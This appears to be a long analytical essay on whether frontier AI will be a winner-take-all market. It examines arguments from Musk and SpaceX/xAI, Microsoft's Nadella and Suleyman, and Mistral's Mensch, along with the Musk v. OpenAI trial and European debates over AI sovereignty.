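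Under oath, Musk was much more modest about xAI's position. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes, he called it the smallest of the AI players, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese models. The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI was "technically a competitor but much, much smaller than OpenAI". This didn't contradict his forecasts, since a small company can still overtake the others later. But modesty also helped his case, because OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had sued to help xAI.

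### Making up for a late start

Musk expects xAI to overtake its rivals because he thinks that computing power decides the race and that he can add it faster than they can. He reportedly told staff in December 2025 that xAI would beat its competitors if it survived the next two or three years.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the fullest version of the argument. Musk's rocket company filed this prospectus on 3 June, four months after it bought xAI. SpaceX told investors that the future of AI depends on "control of the physical stack", meaning chips, data centres and power. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of each token, so a lab can train larger models more often. Better and cheaper models attract more users, and SpaceX believes this reinforces the lab's lead.

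SpaceX wrote that it got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days and the first part of a second site, Colossus II, in 91. It compared this with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison overstates SpaceX's advantage, because it put the first Colossus inside an existing factory, while the two-year figure is for building on an empty site.

If speed matters this much, a latecomer can catch up. Suppose the leader has three gigawatts of computing and adds one a year, while a newcomer starts with none and adds two a year. They are level after three years, and after five the newcomer has ten gigawatts against the leader's eight. In practice the newcomer would catch up sooner, because the leader's oldest chips would be well behind the newest ones.

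In both 2018 and 2026, Musk expected the lab with the most computing power to win, and he now expects to own that lab. In 2018 he gave OpenAI no chance of mattering compared with Google and wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year. xAI has had that much to spend, with capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

At its first-quarter rate, SpaceX would spend about $31 billion on AI equipment in a year, less than a quarter of Meta's lowest forecast for its own capital spending in 2026. SpaceX would have to build far more cheaply than Meta to gain on it. If a newcomer can overtake Google by building faster, another can later overtake SpaceX the same way, so Musk's argument explains how a company takes the lead better than how it keeps it.

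### An advantage in orbit

Data centres in space might give SpaceX a lead that rivals couldn't copy. In February 2026, the month of the merger, Musk told Patel that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, probably closer to 30. He predicted that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing power each year than the total then running on Earth.

SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the mass put into orbit each year since 2023. A competitor that wanted data centres in space would need to have its own rockets or buy launches from SpaceX, which warned that it might put its own payloads ahead of its customers'. If computing in orbit became much cheaper than on the ground, SpaceX could have a lasting lead over every other lab, even if it didn't build the first AGI.

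But SpaceX's plan to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year would, by its own calculation, mean lifting about a million tonnes annually. The whole world launched about 2,600 tonnes in 2025. Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, would have to fly 10,000 times a year, or 27 times a day, carrying 100 tonnes each time. It had not yet delivered a payload to orbit when SpaceX filed the prospectus.

Free sunlight also saves relatively little money. A gigawatt data centre running constantly uses about $700 million of electricity a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, or $3.5 billion over five years. That is 7 percent of the $50 billion it costs to build and equip the centre. The better argument for orbit is that companies on the ground may wait years for a grid connection.

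SpaceX was more careful with investors than Musk was in public, telling them that it might start deploying these satellites "as early as 2028" but that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable. Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, noted the same contrast in an earlier version of the filing. Musk also has a financial reason to be enthusiastic. He will receive about 302 million shares, worth roughly $41 billion at the planned offering price, if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, a thousand times the 100-gigawatt goal.

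### A $26.5 trillion market

In the prospectus, SpaceX claimed to have found "the largest actionable total addressable market" in human history. It estimated the market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. The estimate excluded China and Russia but was still more than a fifth of world output. Oman Observer explains that a total addressable market is the most a company could take in if it captured the whole market, so SpaceX was estimating the market's size with this figure, not predicting who would win it.

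SpaceX's AI division, which includes the social network X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025, or about one part in 8,000 of this market. The division's operating loss had quadrupled in a year to $6.4 billion. SpaceX assigned $22.7 trillion of the AI total to software for businesses, where Anthropic and OpenAI were dominant, according to Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026).

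In its prospectus, SpaceX named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the makers of open models as competitors, and admitted that some had more money and technical resources. It warned that competition could force it to cut prices and that rivals might copy its models through distillation. Such warnings are standard in a prospectus. SpaceX didn't tell investors that it would win the whole market, but elsewhere in the document it wrote about who was best placed "to win the AI race".

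### Renting Colossus to a rival

In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil". Three months later he rented it all of the first Colossus data center, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips and included part of Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments at first. The full rate is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI division.

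Renting computing power to Anthropic is a strange thing for SpaceX to do if the first AGI takes all. Three years of rent come to about $45 billion. If the winner gets $10 trillion and everyone else gets nothing, a deal that lowers SpaceX's chance of winning by half a percentage point costs it $50 billion on average, which is more than the rent. The deal is stranger still if computing power decides the race, because SpaceX is then selling a leading competitor the thing it most needs. In October 2025, Musk put the chance that his next model, Grok 5, would be AGI at 10 percent and rising. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it rented part of that site to Anthropic.

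The rental makes sense if several companies will share the market. An analyst at the data company PitchBook told Axios that the chips were earning little because Grok never attracted enough users to fill Colossus. Renting them out also let SpaceX avoid a write-down of several billion dollars just before its stock-market listing. Musk compared the deal to launching satellites for SpaceX's competitors, and said he could spare the first Colossus because training had already moved to the second.

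Somebody who believed in a single winner could still have signed the agreement to rent chips to Anthropic. SpaceX needs money to stay in the race, and the rent pays for newer chips. Musk may also care more about stopping OpenAI than about stopping Anthropic. He can also take the chips back, because after the first three months either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk also posted that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Being able to cut off a leading lab gives Musk some power over it even if he doesn't build the best model himself.

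The deal is better evidence about Musk's theory than about his beliefs. In May SpaceX was reportedly using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, though it is unclear how much of this was due to weak demand. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, which left it so short of chips that it had to limit its customers' use. Even with computing power to spare, xAI was well behind Anthropic, though more chips may still have helped Anthropic most of all.

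### Who should control AGI?

Musk was the first witness when his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He testified that OpenAI began because Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and because Page had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival ahead of AI's. "We had to have a counterpoint against Google," he said, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*. He compared a superintelligent machine to a very smart child, whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and good.

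He gave the same reason for founding xAI, except that he now wanted a counterweight to OpenAI as well as Google. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had accepted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

Altman testified on 12 May that OpenAI's founders had believed no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Altman had a lot to lose, because Musk wanted him removed from OpenAI's leadership and $150 billion in damages for its nonprofit.

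Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the wider dangers of AI out of the trial. She told Musk's lawyers that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. She added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Fortune, 2026).

On 18 May the jury sided with OpenAI after deliberating for less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU. The jurors found that he had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone who should control AGI.

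SpaceX listed its shares the following month. It had told investors to expect Musk to hold about 82 percent of the votes, enough to choose the entire board. If SpaceX builds the first AGI, the other shareholders won't be able to outvote him.

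## Why does Microsoft's leadership expect more than one winner?

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and built the supercomputers that trained OpenAI's models, years before SpaceX supplied a leading AI lab with computing power. If one lab was going to win everything, Microsoft had backed a strong candidate. But in February 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough* that he didn't see AI becoming a winner-take-all market.

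### Buyers who want a second supplier

Nadella expects more than one winner mainly because he thinks corporate customers won't accept a single supplier of AI models. When he began working on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, Amazon was far ahead and investors told him it was "game over". He disagreed because competing with Oracle and IBM had taught him that corporate customers want more than one supplier. A company with only one supplier can't threaten to leave when the price rises, so it has good reason to keep a second one in business.

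He was right about the cloud. Javaid Sofi writes in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that Amazon now has about 28 percent of the market, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent. The squares of those shares add up to about 1,400, and the smaller sellers add little, so the total stays under 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

But corporate buyers accepted Microsoft's Windows, which ran on more than nine in ten desktop computers in the early 2000s. They had little choice, because most business programs ran only on Windows. Nadella's argument therefore holds only while customers can change models without rebuilding the systems that depend on them.

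Nadella made an exception for some consumer markets, where network effects might produce a single winner. He thought ChatGPT had turned its early start into "real escape velocity". Amodei told Patel a year later that AI has few network effects. If Nadella is right, one company could dominate personal assistants while several share the business market.

Nadella also expected open-source models to limit what closed ones could charge, just as Windows had to compete with free alternatives. If a free model does a job for $2 of computing, and a closed model does it well enough to save the customer an extra $5 of staff time, the closed lab can charge at most $7. This competition stops a lab from charging a high price for abilities that free models already have, but it does much less to limit the price of a new ability. It also depends on somebody continuing to pay for models that they give away.

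Nadella added that if AI proved as powerful as people claimed, "the state is not going to sit around" while private companies spread it across the world. He thought the courts would intervene before any AI ran out of control, because no society would let somebody escape liability by blaming the AI. Patel replied that some country might have looser laws, and Nadella answered that the world already punishes rogue states. But liability, like Hassabis's proposed tests, would do little to restrain a lab that never released its best model. A government might also seize the leading lab, which would leave a single winner.

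Finally, Nadella pointed out that models need storage and ordinary computing as well as AI chips. An agent has to keep records, run programs and look things up in databases, so no lab could take the whole business just by building a model. This is a good reason to expect cloud companies to get a share of the money, but it gives little reason to expect several labs to succeed, since one dominant lab could rent from three clouds or build its own.

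Patel objected that the cloud had once looked like a commodity too, and that AGI might help its owner build better AI and entrench its lead. Nadella agreed about the cloud, saying that "at scale, nothing is commodity", but didn't answer the point about AI research. He predicted an oligopoly, and said the business he likes best is a big market with room for "a couple of winners", one of them Microsoft.

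### Ten percent growth

Nadella also dismissed a company's own claim to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", since a lab that sets its own test can choose one its model will pass. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said. Growth that fast would mean that ordinary businesses were using AI to produce more, and he expected those businesses, rather than technology companies, to be the big winners.

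He compared this to the Industrial Revolution, but his test of 10 percent annual growth is much more demanding. Britain's economy rarely grew by more than 3 percent a year in the early nineteenth century. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent growth and in a little over seven at 10 percent.

Nadella had a contractual reason to dislike labs declaring that they had built AGI. Microsoft's licence at the time didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when OpenAI had built it, so Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's newest technology if the board announced AGI. Growth can still be a reasonable measure of AI's usefulness, but it is a poor measure of who is winning. The economy could grow by 10 percent even if one company owned all the AI, and a lab could gain a decisive lead long before that lead affected growth statistics.

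Patel used the growth figure to question Microsoft's spending. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, so a year of 10 percent growth would add $10 trillion. Microsoft was investing $80 billion, or 0.8 percent of that added output. Patel asked whether Nadella shouldn't be spending $800 billion if he really thought such growth was possible within a couple of years.

Nadella agreed with the reasoning but said that supply and demand have to match at some point. Microsoft's AI revenue was $13 billion a year. If data centre equipment lasts five years, $80 billion of it loses $16 billion in value each year, not far above that revenue. Equipment worth $800 billion would lose $160 billion a year. Even if AI revenue grew tenfold in four years, as Patel projected, it would not cover that loss.

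Nadella expected other companies to build too much computing capacity, and looked forward to renting the excess cheaply in 2027 and 2028. He would not have planned to wait for lower prices if he had expected the first AGI to take everything. By June 2026 computing power was still scarce, and Nadella said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that Microsoft was turning away new AI labs because it didn't have enough.

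### The winner's curse

In November 2025 Nadella went further and suggested that having the best model might be a bad position. He told Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that a model company "may have a winner's curse". In an auction, the winner's curse is that the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize's value. Nadella meant that a lab could pay for all the hard research and then be "one copy away" from having its model commoditized. The profits would go to whoever had the customers' data and the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, information and permissions. That company could train a good open model further on its own data.

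The curse is worse the sooner the copy arrives. If a lab spends $10 billion on a model that then earns $1 billion a month after running costs, it needs ten months to recover its money. It loses $4 billion if an equally good free model ends that income after six months, and makes $5 billion if that happens after 15 months.

The other interviewer, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, replied that Anthropic was keeping a larger share of its revenue after paying for the computing to run its models. This gross margin had risen during 2025 from well below 40 percent to more than 60 percent, while Chinese companies were releasing more free, open models than ever. Nadella answered that companies such as Microsoft would replace any model whose price was too high. Yet Anthropic's margin had grown, so its customers presumably didn't consider the free models good enough for the work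 they valued most. Nadella accepted that a model "better than everybody else with massive distance" would take all.

Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, is a good test of the theory. It was first to a large market and had the scaffolding, because programmers already kept their code on GitHub and wrote it in Microsoft's editor. According to Dylan Patel, its share fell within a year from nearly the whole market to less than a quarter. Its revenue still roughly doubled to about $1 billion a year, because the market had grown about tenfold. Nadella was content with a smaller share of a much bigger business. The case supports his view that being first doesn't settle the outcome, but it counts against his claim that scaffolding matters more than the model. He told Stratechery in June 2026 that the market changed because "Anthropic showed up with a model" and a new way of using it.

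### One model that learns every job

Dwarkesh Patel thought Nadella was describing today's models, which learn during training and then mostly stop. People keep learning at work, and Patel said Nadella was valuable because of his 30 years of experience at Microsoft. A human-level model should be able to learn on the job too. Unlike people, its copies could also pool what they learned.

Ten million copies of a model working for one week would gather about 190,000 years of experience. By the next week, each copy could use what all the others had learned as lawyers, accountants and engineers. The best model would get the most work, learn the most from it and improve faster than the rest. Customers could no longer replace it, because the second-best model wouldn't have learned their jobs. An open model would not help much either, since a download contains only what the model had learned by its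 release. Patel said this "almost looks like a sort of intelligence explosion", though it doesn't require AI to design better AI.

Nadella didn't expect one model to be used everywhere. If one were, and it saw all the data and never stopped learning, he said, "that's game set match and you shut shop". But he said companies were already using several models, just as they use several kinds of database, and the number was growing. He accepted that learning on the job would give a model some network effects, but not in every industry, country and type of customer at once.

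Most of this reply doesn't address the objection. The variety of models in 2025 is little evidence about models that learn from use, because the 2025 models mostly didn't learn that way. A database also doesn't get better at one customer's work by serving another.

His point about industries and countries is stronger. As he explained elsewhere in the interview, European rules already stop Microsoft from sending some customers' data abroad for processing. A bank also has good reason to forbid its supplier from teaching its methods to other banks. If enough customers refuse to have their data pooled, the leading model has to learn each company's work separately, and a rival model can do the same.

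Refusing might be expensive, though, because a lab could offer a large discount to companies that share their data. Those with few secrets would accept. The outcome also depends on how much improvement each extra year of experience brings. If every tenfold increase in experience adds the same improvement, as Altman said of spending, a rival with a tenth of the leader's experience is behind by only one such improvement. Nadella had good reasons to think that pooled learning would produce different winners in different fields, but he didn't show that it couldn't produce a single overall winner.

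*Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets his reply as disbelief in AGI itself. A commenter suggested instead that he expects AI systems to specialise. In February Patel had asked him directly whether AI would automate all intellectual work. Nadella said that whenever AI learned to do one kind of task, people would find another to do. New tasks would slow a model's progress towards doing every job, but they wouldn't stop a model that learned new jobs faster than people did.

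### From forecast to warning

At Davos in January 2026, Nadella still spoke confidently about a variety of models. He said companies could use several, including open ones, and distil their own smaller versions, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026).

Nadella (2026) sounded more worried in June, when he wrote in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* that models can "continuously absorb the expertise of humans and organizations and commoditize it". Patel had described something close to this seven months earlier, but Nadella now treated it as a real danger. He feared a world in which every industry gave up its value to "a few models that eat everything they see".

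Nadella's remedy is for each company to build its own "learning loop". The company writes private tests of whether a model does the company's work well, keeps records of what succeeded, and uses both to train models that it controls. He considers the loop successful if the company can replace the general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up. Such loops would prevent the pooling that Patel described, but only if most companies built them.

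Nadella also wrote that if only a few models captured all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". That month he told the Wall Street Journal that nobody could hand the world's curiosity to a handful of companies and call it progress, according to Business Today's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026). His example was the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies while GDP looked healthy. The example partly weakens his argument, because governments tolerated those losses for decades.

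The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* contrasted the essay with his remark in March 2025 that "the models are getting commoditized", and suggested that commoditization was happening more slowly than he had hoped. The essay does suggest that he had become less certain that several companies would win, since he wouldn't need to campaign for an outcome he was sure of.

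He also argued to Stratechery that month that a world with only two firms would need only two frontier models, but that he expected at least as many firms as there are today, each with its own AI. However, the number of customers doesn't determine the number of suppliers, since millions of businesses can buy electricity from one company.

### A race without medals

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, rejects the idea of a race. On 6 November 2025 he announced a team to build superintelligence. Until recently, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of its models, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*).

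In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described his goal as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would mostly address problems in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, and would have limited autonomy. He wrote that Microsoft rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". He expected his team to need a year or two to produce frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Being that far behind gave him an obvious reason to deny that there was a race.

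In December, he said on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, "I don't think there's really a winning of AGI," according to Inshorts' *AGI is not a race, no medals for 1st, 2nd, 3rd*. He said a race implies medals for the first three and nothing for the fifth, sixth or seventh. He saw no finish line and expected the knowledge to spread everywhere at about the same time, eWeek's *Microsoft vs Google* reports.

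If superintelligence arrives as separate systems for separate fields, different companies could lead in each. But Suleyman's own example suggests this is less likely. He cited a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85 percent of a set of very hard medical cases, compared with about 20 percent for doctors. The system got its best result by coordinating copies of o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model, so the owner of the best general model might lead in many fields at once.

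Suleyman admitted in the essay that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and called this a collective action problem. In December he promised that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). Like the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped two months later, this promise would be hardest to keep if the first AGI took all.

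In June 2026 Suleyman called superintelligence "basically the most valuable technology of all time" and said Microsoft could not depend on another company for it indefinitely, according to Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. This position is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are becoming interchangeable, because a company can safely buy an interchangeable product from anyone.

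The interviewer also recalled a message from Nadella that became public at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. By this account, Nadella didn't want Microsoft to become Intel while OpenAI became Microsoft. He worried that OpenAI would own the platform and keep most of the value, while Microsoft supplied the underlying infrastructure. In private, Nadella evidently took the danger of one dominant AI company seriously, at least when that company might be OpenAI.

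### What Microsoft gains from several winners

Sofi argues that Nadella's advice would send money to Azure. Economists call products that people use together, like cars and fuel, complements. When one becomes cheaper, customers can spend more on the other. In the 1980s Microsoft licensed its operating system to every PC maker that wanted it. The makers undercut one another on price, and Microsoft kept much of the profit. If AI models become cheap and easy to swap, companies that sell the computing and tools around them could benefit in the same way. Azure took in more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year, and its catalogue offers more than 11,000 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral.

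Microsoft would also benefit if OpenAI were the only winner. Its 27 percent stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025. If OpenAI won outright and became worth $10 trillion, the same stake, undiluted, would be worth $2.7 trillion. "Every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well," Nadella told Stratechery. He could have pleased many of his shareholders by emphasizing OpenAI's chances of winning outright, though such a win might also have let OpenAI take over much of Microsoft's software business.

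Neither interest shows that Nadella is wrong. A hospital has the same reasons to want two suppliers no matter who points them out. Ojha noted in *Satya's Convenient Truth* how well the June essay suits Microsoft, but still thought Nadella was "probably right". Sofi also thinks the advice is worth taking.

Microsoft's interest does explain why Nadella's test covers whether a company can change its model but not whether it can change its cloud provider. A company that builds its learning loop with Azure's tools may have to rebuild much of it to leave Azure. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, software licences and charges for moving data out keep customers with their existing cloud providers. From January 2027, European Union law will forbid those data charges.

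## Why do the heads of European labs reject the idea?

Arthur Mensch, the co-founder and head of Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI. He said that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that he was a strong atheist (Hogg, *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, 2025). If AGI can't be built, no lab can take all by building it first.

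Mensch's remark does more to explain why he dislikes the subject than why AGI would be impossible. Engineers can want to build something for religious reasons and still succeed. He also said in the interview that AI would force workers to retrain in about two years instead of ten, so he didn't doubt that it would be powerful.

He gave a fuller argument on the Big Technology Podcast in January 2026, excerpted in Global Advisors' *Quote* (2026). He said that companies are complex systems and that AGI is largely a "north star", a way for developers to say they will keep improving their products. He thought no single system would solve all the world's problems, just as no person can do every task.

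The comparison with people is weak. Few people are both tax lawyers and chemists, because each job takes years to learn, but a model can study both subjects in one training run. Also, under most labs' definitions, AGI would have to do most intellectual work, not all of it.

In June 2026 Mensch told CNBC that employers might come to spend about 10 percent as much on AI as they do on wages. With world wages of around $50 trillion, that would be $5 trillion, according to the transcript of *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026). But he disputes that one system will earn it all, because he thinks most of the value comes from fitting models to each customer. He also warns that a few companies could end up controlling AI, a concern he shares with many of the Americans he criticises.

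### A free model and a paid service

According to Stellar Moments, Mensch told Axios that Mistral had said from the beginning that "the model layer is a free layer", and that "what matters is customization". Nadella makes a similar argument about corporate buyers.

Suppose a manufacturer wants AI to spot faults in turbine blades. The best general model wasn't trained on the factory's sensor readings, so a weaker model trained on ten years of them may do the job better. Other labs can't copy that model without the readings. But the manufacturer has to be able to modify the model, which is why Mistral licenses its models' weights, Mensch explained in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*. Mistral has never relied on free models alone. It also sells closed models, a development platform and subscriptions to its assistant, Le Chat, Fortune (2025) reported.

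Free models threaten Mistral as well as OpenAI. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026) reports that in 2026 a Mistral customer switched to the Chinese open models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. This is good evidence that customers can change models, which is a reason to doubt that there will be a single winner. But it also suggests that this customer didn't think what Mistral added was worth paying double for.

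Mensch told French lawmakers in May 2026 that cloud computing now meant AI, and that Europe had to start with "high-value services" because low-level ones carry less margin, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. If the model is free, the high margin must come from running it well and adapting it. Any cloud company can download the same model and try to do both, so Mensch needs those services to be much harder to copy than the model.

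Jonas Andrulis, the founder and former head of the German lab Aleph Alpha, was less hopeful about selling models. In September 2024 he told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to make a business or justify the investment. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI, including other developers' models. His experience fits both commoditization and a winner-take-all market equally well, because a small lab would struggle to earn back its costs in either case.

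### The information oligopoly

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Mensch told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter that American warnings of extreme risk were "mostly distraction tactics" (Le Monde, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*). Altman had just proposed an international agency for AI, and Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology* a few weeks earlier. Mensch called the extreme risks "still science fiction" and said the real danger in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote. He said the tools for it belonged to the same people who were talking about extreme risks.

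He had already warned of an "information oligopoly" of assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, which he called potential "thought control instruments". A search engine usually offers several links, while an assistant tends to give one answer, and its owner can adjust that answer for every user at once. An assistant wouldn't need to be an AGI to affect an election. Suppose 40 million people vote, 12 million of them ask the same assistant about politics, and its answers lead 2 percent of those 12 million to switch from one candidate to the other. That is 240,000 votes, which changes the margin between the two candidates by 480,000.

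Mensch's warning about power, which isn't a prediction that one company will take all, assumes that a small group of companies can keep a large share of users. He made the same point about countries at the summit, warning that concentration could give a few technology giants too much geopolitical leverage, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).

Mensch's charge of distraction is unfair to Amodei in one respect, because Amodei had raised much the same fear about his own industry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The charge is also convenient for Mensch, since Mistral's Le Chat competes with ChatGPT. A fourth or fifth assistant would reduce each company's influence, but it would also give Mistral some of that influence.

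### Two years

At the May hearing, Mensch said that the next two years would decide whether Europe had its own AI infrastructure or became a "vassal state" of the United States, Digital Today reported. He explained the deadline to CNBC three weeks later. Europe pays about $9 trillion a year in wages, and he estimated that spending on AI would equal 10 percent of that, or $900 billion, which he rounded up to a little over $1 trillion. Europe already pays American companies about $250 billion for digital services. He said the companies reinvest this money in research in the United States, which has a "compounding effect" that will grow if Europe has no alternative.

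If American suppliers spend a fifth of their revenue on research (an invented figure), Europe's $250 billion funds $50 billion of research a year, and $1 trillion would fund $200 billion. Mistral planned to spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026.

Mensch's claim, like the one in Anthropic's 2023 pitch, sets a date after which those behind can't catch up. Both claims came from the heads of companies that needed a great deal of capital. Mensch was addressing lawmakers, but governments are among Mistral's customers, and four months later the company raised €3 billion. In his argument, a lasting lead comes from revenue and scarce hardware, and several American companies could share it. Some American arguments for such a lead instead require AI to improve itself.

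The deadline is hard to reconcile with free models. If open models stay close to the best closed ones, a European company could start in 2030 by downloading one. Mensch answers that chips, memory and electricity are limited, so whoever secures them now will serve the customers. That is a good reason to expect high prices for a few years, but a weaker reason to expect permanent dependence, because chipmakers respond to shortages by building more factories.

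Mistral's plans are also small for a two-year contest. It has committed €4 billion to data centres in France and Sweden and aims for 200 megawatts by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. CNBC's interviewer put American spending on AI infrastructure at more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. If the outcome depends on who builds the most data-centre capacity by 2028, Europe has probably lost already. Mensch's case is stronger if Europe needs only enough capacity for its most important work.

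Events in June supported that more limited case. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days because of the US government's security concerns. European banks, hospitals and public bodies suddenly lost their best tools, Huxiu reports. This showed that a foreign government could cut them off even though no company had won the market. But a hospital can protect itself with a second supplier and a tested backup, and neither has to come from a European frontier lab.

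### Build or surrender

By the autumn some European leaders thought the continent should stop trying to build the most advanced models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe could benefit enormously from AI without developing the frontier technology. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thought a competitive European frontier lab was unrealistic.

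Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay, "Build or surrender", calling it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China. He argued that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Five days later he said that without its own frontier models Europe would get "leftovers" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Jarek Kutylowski, the head of the German translation company DeepL, agreed that Europe needed its own models. He noted that software companies now spend money on AI that they used to spend on engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

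The think tank Bruegel starts from a premise much like Mensch's but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that models converge quickly because rivals can copy them, so it makes little sense to obsess over "a race nobody can dominate for long", and that Europe should put more effort into using AI in industry. That is the obvious policy if a model really is a free layer.

Mensch answers that users of open models don't decide what is released next, when, or under which licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) applies the same argument to Mistral. The company presented its new model, Large 4, as open-weight on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month, but by 26 October it had published neither the weights nor a licence. Cornelißen argues that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is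 still somebody else's, though under a more familiar legal system, and that the important question is how much it would cost to switch to another supplier. Cornelißen adds that both sides have a commercial interest, since Mistral wants capital for six times as much computing power and its opponents build their products on models they buy.

Mensch had described a middle course in July, in a panel discussion titled *Who Controls AI?* (2026). He compared AI to energy, saying that a country can import some of it but not too much, and that a country that also exports AI has leverage. That goal requires Europe to be one of several AI suppliers, but it doesn't require Europe to reach AGI first.

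### Europeans who expect superintelligence

Not every European in AI agrees with Mensch. Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in London, expects AGI within a few years, though he now works for an American company. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence. Connor Leahy, who founded the London start-up Conjecture, argued in 2024 that the race to AGI could end in human extinction. He thinks the first superintelligence would be decisive, but that its owner would lose along with everyone else.

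A group of researchers, some with ties to MIT, Google DeepMind and Oxford, published a scenario called *Europe 2031* the day before Anthropic's June suspension. It follows a European civil servant who can't persuade her superiors to invest in AI faster, and by 2031 the European Union is close to collapse. Europe fails because it lacks access to the best models and the computing power to build its own, which doesn't require a single company to win.

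The Belgian author Caudron rejects the scenario's conclusion in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. Caudron argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate the others without bringing down the world order it also depends on, so Europe should concentrate on useful models instead of the most powerful ones. The risk of collapse may deter a government that would suffer from it, but less so one that expects to come out ahead. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects more to what Europe would give up. She thinks the scenario would have Europe agree to almost anything for access to American models, including energy and planning concessions for the big cloud companies.

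### After the September funding round

Mensch began to describe AI in stronger terms around September 2026, when a €3 billion round valued Mistral at €21 billion, up from €12 billion in May. *Arthur Mensch*, a profile in an online archive of interviews, quotes him saying that labs are building systems that "can be more intelligent than humans in many domains, including in research". He said he certainly didn't believe in a singularity, meaning runaway progress, because the idea assumes that nothing will slow progress down.

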